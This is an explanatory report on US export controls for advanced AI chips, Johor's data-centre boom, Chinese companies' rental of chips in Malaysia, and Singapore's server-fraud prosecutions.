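# Data-Centre Hubs in Southeast Asia and the Gulf and the Spread of Advanced AI Chips

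## What AI chip export controls restrict, and how chips reach users abroad

The United States controls the sale of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep China from obtaining them. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US government licence to ship such chips to China. Since November 2023, they have also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

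Meanwhile, data-centre companies have installed large numbers of the same chips outside both countries, in Singapore, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Much of this trade is lawful. Some of it let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy, and US prosecutors allege that some of it was smuggling. The rules have changed repeatedly, most recently on 19 November 2026, so whether a deal was legal often depends on its date.

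### Chips, clusters and megawatts

In this report, an advanced AI chip is a processor powerful enough to need a US export licence for some destinations. Nvidia's H100 is the familiar example, followed by the H200 and the Blackwell series. These chips can do many more multiplications at once than a laptop processor can. This matters because an AI model is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training feeds data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until the output improves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the most ambitious of the US rules, is based on the observation that developers of the best models have increased the computing power they use by many orders of magnitude in a decade.

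Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips. A training run of 10^26 operations was large by the standards of early 2025. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, the run would take one chip about 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips working together a little over three months. Running a finished model takes less computation but still requires many chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills a terabyte of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes thirteen of them to hold one copy, and a service with millions of users runs many copies.

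Developers usually announce data centres' capacity in megawatts, which gives a rough estimate of how many chips they can run. Nvidia specifies that its standard server of eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If cooling, networking and electrical losses add 30% (an assumption, and efficient sites add less), each chip needs about 1.66 kilowatts, and 100 megawatts can run about 60,000 H100s. With no overhead, it could run about 78,000. Newer chips each draw more power but do more work per watt, so the same 100 megawatts supports fewer of them but provides more computing power.

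In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look more closely at any data centre able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a legal briefing. Ten megawatts is enough to run six to eight thousand H100s.

### How a control works

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

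For chips, the item test is a number. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, its rule of October 2023, BIS defined a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the maker's data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The final figure is the sum over all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest sum counts.

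Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure relies on sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips zeros. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, at about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The think tank IFP notes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the H200 has more memory but the same processing performance, so its TPP is also the same.

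The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also meets the test if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the control if their TPP is below 4,800.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise US concerns about national security and missile technology, respectively. Saudi Arabia is in D:4. The UAE was too, until BIS moved it to the more favoured group A:5 in July 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Malaysia and Singapore are in none of the three D groups.

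The end-user test applies to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a company based in Shenzhen counts as Chinese. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a trade blacklist of companies that need a licence for US goods and seldom get one. The end-use test covers work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence, among other things. When a licence is required, BIS reviews the application under one of three preset policies: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case judgment.

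These duties still apply after a chip's first sale. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, meaning any change of end user or end use. A Malaysian company needs a US licence to sell its servers to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia.

Few of these chips are made in the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. They fall under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulation, gives the rule's wording as of January 2025. A foreign-made chip is subject to US rules if it passes two tests. First, it must meet the performance thresholds and be the direct product either of listed American technology or software, or of a factory, or a major component of a factory, that is itself such a product. Second,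 the seller must know that the chip is going to a covered destination. Almost every leading chip factory depends on American tools, so the first test excludes almost none of them. The second test once covered only countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but since January 2025 it has covered the whole world.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The October 2022 controls applied to China and certain companies on the Entity List. BIS reasoned that China's military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance, and that even small quantities of advanced chips would help them.

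A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the Gulf states. It set a presumption of denial for D:5 destinations, such as China, and a presumption of approval for the others, such as the United Arab Emirates, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. In October 2024 BIS added a faster route for data centres outside the D:5 countries, allowing operators that passed a security review to become "validated end users" and receive chips without a licence for each order.

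With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the *Framework* already mentioned, BIS sought to control where in the world anyone could assemble a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Earlier controls had aimed to stop small numbers of chips from reaching particular users. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and set terms by destination. Companies from eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could still buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Nothing changed for China and the other D:5 countries. All other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, faced limits on quantity.

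BIS expressed these limits in TPP, which means little to most readers. The right-hand column below divides them by the TPP of an H100.

| Limit for countries outside the allied list and D:5 | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to one buyer in a year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences for one country, total for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
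| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The results are such round numbers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) very probably started from a number of H100s. BIS meant the allowance for validated companies to keep those companies about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need.

The 100-megawatt site worked out above comes to about 950 million TPP, more than a whole country's ordinary allocation over three years. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its allocation doubled, enough for one such site but not quite two. But chips belonging to validated companies did not count against the country's total. Validated companies from the United States and the allied countries could also build in such a country, so long as they kept no more than 7% of their computing power in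 any one country outside the allied list and no more than 25% in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule would therefore probably have allowed big data centres in Johor or Abu Dhabi, but under the control of American cloud companies or of local ones that had accepted American security conditions.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to "second-tier status", and it promised a replacement. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, through a new rule that also covers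 remote access and sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For the eighteen months in between, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations but officials declined to apply it, and exporters could not be sure which of the older requirements incorporated into it were still in force. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed one of them in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau still needed a licence, as they had since 17 November 2023, even if the subsidiary taking delivery was in a country with no licence requirement of its own. BIS added that, "until further notice", bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

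By then Washington had also loosened the oldest part of the system. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, BIS reviews applications to sell H200-class chips to users in China and Macau case by case, where it used to presume denial. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which lets in the H200 and AMD's MI325X and keeps out Nvidia's Blackwell line. The seller has to meet a long list of conditions:

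- American customers wait no longer for their own orders as a result, and the sales take no factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- The total sent to China and Macau, measured in TPP, stays within half of what the seller has shipped of that product to customers in the United States.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user gets the chips, either physically or over a network.
- The seller names every intended remote user located in, or with a parent company in, China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
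- An independent American laboratory, working in the United States, tests a sample from every shipment.

BIS expected about a hundred extra applications a year. The rule changes how officials weigh an application and guarantees nobody a licence.

It also applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for re-exports from third countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. As a result, a Chinese company may have a fair chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai but almost none for the same chips in Johor, even though it might seem easier for Washington to monitor them there. BIS did not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that the conditions depend on each shipment passing through an American laboratory, and chips already abroad would not pass through one.

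### Three channels

People outside the United States get chips, or the use of them, through the hubs in three main ways. These ways differ in who has the hardware and who gets the computing power, and the law treated them very differently until November 2026.

In physical diversion, somebody buys chips under one name, for one declared place or purpose, and they end up with a user who could not have bought them openly. The restricted user then both holds and uses the chips. This has been illegal throughout, because sending an H100 on from Malaysia to China required a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have presumed to deny. It was hard to stop because the earlier sale, of an H100 to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, needed no licence that BIS was enforcing, so the agency had no application on file and no conditions to check. BIS gave this as a reason for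 worldwide licensing in January 2025, when it wrote that the requirement would let it see where chips were and who was using them. It also cited press reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. In that variant, delivery to the subsidiary is itself a violation, even if the chips never enter China.

Remote access lets a restricted user use chips without possessing them. A data-centre owner or a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips) holds the hardware in Johor or Singapore, and the customer in China sends work to it over a network. US law allowed this for most of the period. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it took the same view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access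 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The company had to be sure it was renting out only the use of the machine, because selling the machine to the same customer would have required a licence.

BIS narrowed this freedom a little in May 2025. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025) warned that a licence might be needed to supply chips to a cloud provider, or to help it train models, for a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country. But the warning applied where the supplier had "knowledge" that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also forbade companies to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning facts that would require them to apply for a licence, and threatened to put foreign firms on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule. Still, the warning did not obviously cover a Chinese internet company training a commercial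 chatbot on rented chips in Malaysia. The status of those older rentals is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about them in the November 2026 rule "significant but contestable".

Licensed installation is the channel that governments negotiate over. The owner, or the exporter on its behalf, applies to BIS for permission to install the chips in a data centre in a third country. A local company or an American cloud provider holds the chips, and the licence determines who may use them, which can include local ministries and businesses, American AI developers, and customers elsewhere in the region. From November 2023 the Gulf states got their advanced chips this way, so BIS could refuse applications, limit quantities, or set conditions on security and on who could rent the machines. Ordinary buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence until November 2026, so BIS had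 no such control over their purchases before then.

A single data centre can involve more than one of these channels. Chips that arrived lawfully can later be rented to a Chinese customer or smuggled out, and a licence is effective only to the extent that violations can be detected. BIS can send officials to count servers, but this shows only where the chips are, not who is using them.

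## Johor: why the data centres came and who rents them

Johor is the southernmost state of mainland Malaysia, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Its data centres could power about 10 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment in 2021 and 1,110 MW by August 2026, more than any other market in Asia-Pacific except Tokyo and Singapore. These figures come from the property consultancy Knight Frank, cited in *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026).

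Some of this equipment runs shopping sites and social media. The US government is concerned about the AI chips, because Chinese companies that could not buy such chips have rented them in Malaysia.

### Why developers chose Johor

The boom began when Singapore's government stopped approving large new data centres in 2019. A decade of building had strained the city-state's land, water and electricity, and the pause lasted until 2022. Johor benefited by far the most. A Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), put the resulting investment there at $35 billion.

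Singapore ended its pause on new data centres in 2022, but it approves only those that meet its sustainability requirements. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, which monitors economies in East and Southeast Asia, judges that some smaller operators can afford to meet these terms, but that they are less workable for hyperscalers, the cloud companies that build in hundreds of megawatts. The companies that needed the most space therefore still had a reason to build elsewhere after the pause, and most of Johor's growth came after 2022.

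Johor is also close enough to Singapore to work almost as an extension of it. Many of the region's undersea cables come ashore in Singapore, and a data centre in Johor can connect to them cheaply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so 50 kilometres of cable adds half a millisecond to a round trip, which no user would notice. Operators can also call in engineers from Singapore for urgent repairs.

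This closeness matters most for services that people use live, such as chatbots and online shops. A training run exchanges little data with the outside world until it finishes, so it could take place almost anywhere with enough chips and power. Customers who train models care more about land, electricity and lawful access to chips.

Land in Johor is cheaper and much more plentiful than in Singapore. YTL Power, a Malaysian utility company, has doubled its planned data-centre capacity in the Johor district of Kulai from 600 MW to 1,200 MW, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. The planned total is more than the combined capacity of all the data centres now operating in the state.

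Electricity is cheap too. AMRO found that Malaysia's average tariff in 2024 was the lowest of the five large Southeast Asian economies it compared, though a revision in July 2025 may have raised data centres' bills by 10–14%. But the tariff probably matters less than one might expect. A 100 MW site running at full load uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each US cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $8.8 million to its annual bill. Such a site can run 60,000 H100s, which would cost $1.8 billion at $30,000 each, a commonly quoted price. Saving two cents a kilowatt-hour is therefore worth about 1% of the price of the chips each year.

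Getting connected quickly is worth far more. Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the national utility, says its fast-track scheme has cut the wait for a grid connection from 36 months to as little as 12 (The Star, *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth in data centre demand*, 2026). A developer who gets power two years earlier collects two more years of rent while the chips are still new.

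Electricity and water seemed plentiful when developers made their plans. TNB expected its reserve margin, the spare generating capacity above peak demand, to be 28–36% between 2024 and 2030, compared with the 20–35% that the International Energy Agency recommends. Malaysia also has heavy rainfall and large reservoirs, and AMRO ranks it among the region's least water-stressed countries.

Malaysia offers data-centre companies generous tax breaks. Under the main scheme, a new company can deduct 60% or 100% of its capital spending from its taxable income, or choose a reduced tax rate of 10% or 15%. Malaysia's ordinary company rate is 24%, so a full deduction on RM1 billion of spending (about $245 million) saves up to RM240 million in tax. The percentage depends on conditions such as local hiring and help for local suppliers. A separate programme can exempt companies from import duties, which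 is useful because the industry imports most of its equipment.

In January 2025 Malaysia and Singapore agreed to create the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone to improve connections between them and attract investors. The zone accounted for 66.2% of the RM56 billion of investment approved in Johor across all industries in the first half of 2025, according to Newswav's *Nation charts strong 3rd-quarter momentum as investment and trade surge into 2026*. But it can't have started the data-centre boom, because Johor already had about 80% of Malaysia's operating data-centre capacity in 2024.

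AMRO argues that the technology split between the United States and China also made Malaysia attractive as neutral ground for both. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Johor, and so have China's Tencent and Alibaba.

None of these advantages is unique. The Indonesian island of Batam is also next to Singapore, and Firmus Technologies is planning a 360 MW AI data centre there, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. AMRO attributes Malaysia's lead partly to administration. Indonesia has no single office that handles investment approvals, while Malaysia has published national rules on where data centres may go and how efficient they must be. Investors also trust Malaysia's courts and regulators more than Indonesia's, especially on data privacy.

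### Approved, contracted, connected and used

On 4 November 2026 Johari Ghani, Malaysia's investment and trade minister, said the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports the figure but not how much of this capacity exists. Most of it can't exist, because the energy ministry expected peak demand from all users, including homes and factories, to be 21,300 MW in 2026 (Bernama, *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026*, 2026).

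The utility's figures are much smaller for the later stages. *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*, citing the brokerage RHB Research, reports that TNB has signed supply agreements with 59 projects and that developers have completed 36 of them. Focus Malaysia reports how much power data centres were actually drawing.

| Stage | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum demand of the minister's 117 data centres | 23,500 MW | November 2026 |
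| Supply agreements signed with TNB, 59 projects | 8,300 MW | early 2026 |
| Completed projects, at their full agreed maximum, 36 projects | 4,500 MW | early 2026 |
| Power actually drawn | 1,054 MW | March 2026 |

So in early 2026 Malaysia's completed data centres were drawing less than a quarter of the power TNB had agreed to supply them, and less than a twentieth of the minister's total. But their use is growing fast, up from 485 MW a year earlier.

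The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates the maximum electricity demand of Johor's data centres at about 3,800 MW, which is 51% of the total for Peninsular Malaysia and nearly one and a half times the state's current electricity demand. The head of the state investment agency counts 65 data-centre projects at some stage of approval, and the tracking site Baxtel lists 31 in operation.

Knight Frank's 1,110 MW for Johor is larger than the 1,054 MW that TNB's data-centre customers drew in March, probably because it is a later figure and counts the power that finished halls can supply, which tenants take up gradually. Older figures are harder to reconcile. Fortune (2025) gave a capacity of more than 1,500 MW for 2024, while the Knight Frank data that AMRO uses show 397 MW operating in Johor that year and another 899 MW to come. Fortune's figure almost certainly includes unfinished centres.

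The investment figures need similar care, because an approval records what a company intends to spend. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2% of all approved investment. Choy (2025) reports in *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* that the government approved 143 data-centre projects worth RM144.4 billion in the four and a half years to June 2025.

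Approvals were already slowing before the new American rule of November 2026. TechRepublic reports RM34.6 billion for the first quarter, and BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026) reports RM95.8 billion for the first half. By subtraction, approvals were about RM61 billion in the second quarter and about RM28 billion in the third. A few very large projects can change a quarter's total substantially, so the drop may not be a trend.

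New investment is also going to other parts of Malaysia. Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, had RM33.5 billion of investment of all kinds approved in the first quarter of 2026, about twice Johor's RM16.9 billion, according to The Star's *Malaysia secures RM92.8bil approved investments in 1Q 2026* (2026).

### Why operators reserve power they may never use

A developer can't promise a tenant 100 MW without an agreement for the power, so it has to reserve the power before it knows who will use it. It also has reasons to reserve too much. A Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators sign early to lock in the price of electricity, and that the possible profit could outweigh the penalty for leaving the power unused.

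The penalty for using less power than declared is small. Data centres must use 85% of the demand they declare during their first four years, and pay RM8.50 a month for each kilowatt they fall short, according to W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026). Even if TNB measures the shortfall against the full declared demand, an operator that declares 100 MW and uses 50 would owe RM425,000 a month, or about $1.25 million a year.

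The unused 50 MW could run about 30,000 H100s. Rented at an assumed $2 an hour each (prices vary widely), they would bring in more than $500 million a year. The operator or its tenant would have to buy the chips first, but even a modest chance of landing such a contract justifies the penalty. Idle power may cost more than the penalty alone. RHB Research describes all the contracts as "take-or-pay" for the first five years, which suggests that operators also pay for some electricity they do not use.

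Reservations like these can leave the utility with substations that nobody needs. In June 2025 data centres were using 603 MW, or 47% of the 1,276 MW they had declared. A deputy minister told parliament that the regulator, the Energy Commission, thought some applications were probably speculative. He warned that this could create stranded assets, meaning equipment that never earns back its cost, and that other customers could end up paying for them.

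The government has since tightened the process. Operators now declare their demand year by year instead of claiming the maximum at once. A new project also needs approval from a task force under two ministers, which asks for proof of financing and of signed customers. These rules should make future figures more reliable, but they do not reduce the amounts in agreements TNB has already signed.

Official forecasts assume that Malaysia will eventually use most of that power. The energy ministry told parliament in July 2026 that data centres could consume up to 73,274 gigawatt-hours in 2035, or 31% of the country's electricity, up from 7% in 2026. That is an average of 8.4 gigawatts, about the same as the total in all the agreements TNB has signed. The forecast is far too high if a large share of the intended customers never arrive.

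### How Chinese companies rent chips

Many of those intended customers were Chinese. The source who spoke to Mustaffa said operators may have reserved half of their future capacity for Chinese clients. Press reports name TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba among the tenants.

Alibaba can own a data centre in Johor, but as a Chinese company it needs a US licence to receive H100s there. To use such chips without a licence, it had to rent them from another owner.

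A lease can involve three companies. One owns the building and provides power and cooling. Another, a cloud company with no Chinese parent, buys and installs the servers. Until November 2026, BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement for deliveries to such a buyer in Malaysia. The third company, the Chinese customer, rents a set number of chips for a fixed period. It sends its data and code over a network, trains a model, and downloads the weights. The cloud company still owns and maintains the chips.

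For the customer, renting a whole cluster is nearly as good as owning one. It gets the same computing power and keeps the models it trains. But it can't move the chips to China or resell them, and the owner can cut it off, for instance if Washington changes the rules.

Lawyers generally treated this as legal because BIS, in opinions of 2009 and 2014, interpreted "export" in a way that left cloud computing outside the controls. When a company in Shenzhen runs a program on a server in Johor, the server itself is not sent to China. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS applied similar reasoning to software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, so long as the foreigner could not download or otherwise receive the code.

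That reasoning works well for keeping track of objects but badly for limiting how much computing power Chinese developers have, because a rented chip trains a model just as fast as a smuggled one. In 2009 the difference hardly mattered, since nobody was training AI models on tens of thousands of rented chips. By the time it did matter, companies had signed large contracts relying on the old opinions. BIS kept its basic position until its rule of November 2026, which requires licences for chips that will serve large Chinese rentals.

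### The engineers with hard drives

In the best-known case, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP article in Fortune, summarises the report and Malaysia's response.

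Carrying data by plane can be the fastest way to move it, so it is not necessarily a sign of secrecy. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) fits on a few dozen large hard drives but takes about three months to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. The finished model is much smaller, and the trillion-weight model described earlier fits on a single drive at 8 bits a weight.

Malaysia's trade ministry said on 18 June 2025 that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It announced no finding against the engineers or the data centres. A finding seemed unlikely, because the ministry also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It added that evading export controls was illegal, and that Malaysia would help other governments monitor trade in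 goods they controlled.

On the facts in AFP's summary, the arrangement appears to have been legal under American law. The chips stayed in Malaysia, the data came from China, and the 2009 opinion covered the rental. A violation would have required something else, such as a Chinese parent behind the company that received the servers, or a supplier who knew that the models were for military intelligence. AFP mentions neither. The case mainly illustrates how a Chinese developer could legally train a model on chips that it was barred from buying.

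### How much computing power this adds up to

Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips Chinese companies might be renting in Malaysia. Data centres there drew 1,054 MW in March 2026. At the earlier figure of 1.66 kilowatts per H100, that could run about 635,000 H100s if every server held AI chips and worked at full power. The number rented to Chinese companies depends on how much of the power goes to AI chips and how much of that serves Chinese customers, and outsiders can only guess at both shares.

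| Assumption | Share of power used by AI chips | Chinese share of those chips | H100s rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 20% | 32,000 |
| Middle | 50% | 35% | 110,000 |
| High | 100% | 50% | 320,000 |

The high case is very unlikely, because Malaysian data centres also run a lot of ordinary cloud services. Its 50% figure comes from the one unnamed source, who was talking about future capacity, not the share of existing chips that Chinese clients used. The other percentages are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer changes. The true figure could also be below the low case.

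The table may also understate computing power, because Blackwell chips do more work per watt than H100s. It leaves out whatever Chinese companies rent in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or elsewhere, so it isn't an estimate of their total use abroad.

Even in the low case, there would be enough H100s for the three-month training run of 10^26 operations described earlier, if they were all in one cluster. If they were split among several sites and customers, they would be much less useful for such a run, though still good for running finished models.

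Chinese companies account for only part of the demand in Johor. According to Focus Malaysia, YTL decided to double its Kulai plan because of demand from Western operators. American companies were also the largest foreign investors in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion across all industries, compared with about RM38 billion each from Chinese and Singaporean companies. Since November, lenders have grown wary of projects built for Chinese tenants. Losing those tenants would hurt the operators that built for them, but the state's data centres would still have other customers.

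### What Johor gains

Data centres bring Johor a lot of construction but few permanent jobs. AMRO estimates that a typical centre employs 30–50 permanent staff, which means roughly 900 to 1,600 people across the 31 centres operating in Johor. The government expected similarly few jobs from 25 approved projects, 1,429 in total or about 57 each.

Ministers sometimes quote much larger numbers. Newswav reports an official count of 105,486 job opportunities from digital investments between 2021 and mid-2025. But that count covers the whole digital sector, and an "opportunity" in an approved project is not yet a job. A fairer argument for the industry is that it also provides work for maintenance firms, electricians and other contractors, who are left out of the count of permanent staff.

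AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value added from building and equipping a data centre stays in Malaysia, mostly in construction, because the servers and much of the other equipment come from abroad. Once the centre is running, about 70% of the value added in its operating costs stays, mainly through rent and utility bills. Malaysia therefore benefits most from centres that stay busy for years.

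The national investment agency projected that data centres would add RM14.1 billion to the economy in 2025, according to TechNode Global. That is less than 1% of Malaysia's annual output of around RM2 trillion. Tax breaks reduce what the government collects.

Some officials want better terms. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment for the Selangor state government, told Reuters that data centres had "delivered limited spillover to the local economy". Selangor now asks for 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. Even if companies offered more skilled jobs, Johor would find it harder to fill them because Singapore's employers are just across the strait. About 60% of the 1.8 million Malaysians working abroad are in Singapore.

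### What it costs

The largest burden from the data centres is their demand for electricity. Data centres used a record 9.3% of Malaysia's power in the second week of August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026), and officials expected to need another 9 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2032. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm BMI that Johor's new centres will need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, or 18% of Peninsular Malaysia's supply. That would absorb more than 90% of the net increase in generation over the period.

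BMI thinks Johor may run short of transmission capacity before it runs short of generating capacity. Big grid projects usually take five to ten years, so TNB's fast track, which offers a connection in 12 months, probably works mainly where nearby substations still have room. As those substations fill up, Johor may lose the speed that made it attractive.

The government says households will not pay for any of this. A deputy minister told the Senate that developers must bear the cost of upgrading the grid and the water system, according to The Vibes' *Ministry rules out domestic water tariff increase to support data centre expansion*. But a developer that goes bankrupt or abandons its project can't keep paying, so the regulator worries about stranded assets.

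The data centres' water use has caused more public anger than current figures would suggest, because the concern is about future demand. In 2025 Johor's data centres used 9.07 million litres a day, or 0.6% of the state's consumption. AMRO estimates that each 100 MW of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres a day. At that rate, Johor's 3,800 MW would use 160 million litres a day, roughly a tenth of the state's current consumption. Actual use per megawatt in 2025 was probably about half AMRO's rate, which would lower the share to around 5%.

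In late 2025 Johor banned two types of very water-intensive data centre, which can need up to 50 million litres a day. The Chinese company ZDATA says its Johor centre uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed cooling system that reuses its water.

National officials still see a problem with water supply. In October 2026 Johari told parliament that states sometimes approved projects without considering how much water they had (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). A month later Saidina (2026) reported in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup* that companies would not get permission for new data centres unless they could secure enough water without affecting households.

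People who live near the sites complain of dust, noise and pylons. In 2026, residents of two townships in Iskandar Puteri, in the south of the state, objected to a data centre under construction nearby, in what Reuters called the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. Mustaffa and colleagues at the Straits Times checked maps and satellite images and found more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri, about a fifth of them apparently built since late 2025. They could not tell how many of the towers serve data centres, but the head of the state investment agency said that the power and water companies had brought forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035.

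It is unclear whether the pylons lower house prices. One owner near a new 64 MW data centre put her house up for sale, partly because of the power lines, and had only two enquiries in six months. She blamed this on a crowded market, and Johor did have 4,222 completed homes and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, the most of any Malaysian state. Scientific evidence does not show that living at such distances from the lines is harmful, but a local property consultant says many buyers avoid them anyway.

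## Servers shipped through Singapore and Malaysia: the smuggling prosecutions

A Chinese company could probably rent H100s in Johor lawfully, but shipping them on to China required a licence. Since February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies over servers that went to Malaysia. US prosecutors allege in several cases that Nvidia hardware went to China through Southeast Asia. One important defendant in New York has pleaded guilty, but the largest cases have not come to trial, so most of the details about them are still allegations.

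### The Singapore fraud case

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. Police made arrests on 26 February 2025, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. At a press conference on 3 March, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that two American server makers, Dell and Super Micro, had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia. Singapore had asked the Malaysian and US governments for information.

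Prosecutors charged fraud because Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Breaking an American licensing rule is not in itself a crime there, but lying to a supplier to obtain goods carries up to 20 years in prison. The accused allegedly told the server makers that their own companies would be the end users. Prosecutors should not need to prove that any server reached China, so a conviction would show that the buyers lied about who would use the servers but would not establish who used them.

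In March 2025 prosecutors told the court that the case involved $390 million of transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). About $250 million related to Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International. The other $140 million related to Li Ming, a Chinese national, according to Singapore Law Watch.

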